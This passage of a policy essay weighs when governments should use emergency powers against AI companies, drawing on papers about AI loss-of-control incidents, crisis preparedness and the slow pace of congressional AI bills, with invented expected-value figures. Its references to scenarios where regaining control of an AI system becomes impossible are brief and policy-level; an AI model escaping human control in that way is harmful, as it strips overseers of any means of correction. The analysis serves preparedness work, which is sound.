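Some people expect governments to expand their powers over AI rather than cut them back. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argued that if the Trump administration gave up its light-touch approach, it would probably impose even harsher rules when more powerful models arrived. This is Higgs's ratchet applied to AI, and it implies a negative d. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in public administration, predicts that governments will roll back crisis-driven expansions selectively, not completely. If so, officials need to ask which parts of a power would survive. For example, a government might still be able to demand information from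 AI companies but no longer be able to suspend a model, even if suspension was the power it needed.

### What holding back can cost

Holding back can also do political damage, which the calculation includes only if d is measured against what would happen after a failure to act. In Baker's account, the Trump administration used the Defense Production Act only sparingly in the first months of COVID-19, and in July 2020 CNN reported that front-line workers were in dire need of masks, gowns and gloves. The next administration told industry what to expect and then used the act more fully. Congress did not take the act away in response to either approach. The early caution left health workers short of equipment and does not seem to have preserved any authority.

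Officials can also lose credibility, whether they act or not. The forum post *Should we cry “wolf”?* uses the fable to list arguments on both sides. Villagers who turn out for a tiny wolf may stay home next time, but if they ignore it, they may find it easier to ignore a slightly larger one, and so on up to a full-grown wolf. These are only possible arguments, with no evidence of how people respond to real alarms about AI.

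Waiting can also make a power harder to use even if the law stays the same. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about restraining AI rather than limiting the use of emergency powers, argues that halting AI development will cause more visible harm as the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on AI. People may also come to value AI companions and medical advances, though job losses or misuse could turn opinion the other way. If officials save a shutdown power until 2030, the president may by then be unwilling to use it.

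The strongest reason to act early is that there may be no second emergency to save the power for. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates catastrophic incidents in which regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the second kind, the benefit of acting in time is far greater than anything officials could gain by holding back. Even a small chance of such an incident is enough to change whether they should hold back. A 1 percent chance that an order would prevent $1 trillion of harm by itself adds $10 billion to b, nearly seven times the $1.5 billion bar.

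How much a government loses by lacking a power also depends on what else it can do. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) rated 13 government capabilities, such as containing a model's deployment, against a range of AI crisis scenarios. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them, so the response would fail if any one of the 12 were missing. The paper describes its ratings as provisional because they covered only 13 of 65 capabilities and at most two people rated each one.

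If they are right about such scenarios, a legal power is worth a lot only when everything else is ready. Suppose a response needs the power and 11 other capabilities, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being ready. All 11 would be ready only 31 percent of the time. L would then fall from 10 to about 3.1, and the bar from $1.5 billion to about $0.5 billion. The benefit of acting in the present emergency would shrink in the same way if that response also needed all 12.

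### How fast Congress can replace a lost power

Losing a power matters less if Congress can restore it before the next emergency. If there were an even chance of that, the bar in the example would fall by half, to $0.75 billion. Congress can restore a power within weeks if a large bill is already moving, as it did in 2020 when it suspended the ban on money market guarantees.

A crisis can also prompt Congress to create new powers, though so far it has moved slowly on AI. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Four months later it was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill might not have covered the breach, because it applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the breach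 began in a test with an unreleased model.

Other bills have moved no faster. In September, with only one week of work left before the House's election break, Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI has not moved since it reached a Senate committee that month. On 2 December he declared AI a national emergency in a speech, but the declaration had no legal effect because only a president can make one (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). Sanders plans to try again in January.

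At this pace, Congress might replace a lost power in time for an emergency two years later, but not for one six weeks later, which is how soon the Hugging Face disclosure came.

### Narrow, time-limited and documented orders

Officials can usually issue an order narrower than a full shutdown. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a shutdown prevents $2 billion of harm and has a d of 0.3. Subtracting the expected later cost of $1.5 billion leaves a net benefit of $0.5 billion. A narrower order might prevent only $1.6 billion of harm but have a d of 0.1, which lowers the expected later cost to $0.5 billion and leaves a net benefit of $1.1 billion. A narrow order is better whenever the benefit it gives up now is smaller than the later cost it avoids.

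A narrow order would restrict the dangerous function or the risky users and leave the rest of the service running. *The Closing Window* recommends that limits on AI development ideally let people keep using existing systems, because this does less economic and political damage. The June order did nearly the opposite, since it cut off customers but left Anthropic free to train new models.

Critics of an emergency power can demand an expiry date and published reasons instead of its abolition. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes similar safeguards for governments that use AI systems in a crisis: automatic expiry, independent boards that can revoke permission, and mandatory public reports. These would suit orders against AI companies just as well, but they won't satisfy every critic. In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, the law professors Chachko and Linos defend wider use of emergency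 powers under what they call a restrictive and non-partisan framework. Critics on the law blog Notice & Comment still described their proposal as unlawful abuse for "good" ends.

Officials can write a narrow order only if they know where the danger is. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends placing government auditors inside AI companies, agreeing in advance on what would trigger a response plan, and holding regular drills. Mengesha and colleagues add that governments could cheaply name a lead agency now for each kind of AI crisis. Winter and Bullock argue more generally that the better informed a government is, the less heavy-handed its emergency response has to be.

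A narrow order can fail, and the emergency may grow while officials prepare a stronger one. If there is a serious chance of permanently losing control of a system, officials should act with full force and publish their reasons afterward. Nobody has shown that using narrow orders in lesser emergencies makes a power last longer, and the state evidence on strictness gives reason to doubt that it does. But narrow orders do less damage to bystanders such as Legion, and judges are more likely to uphold them.
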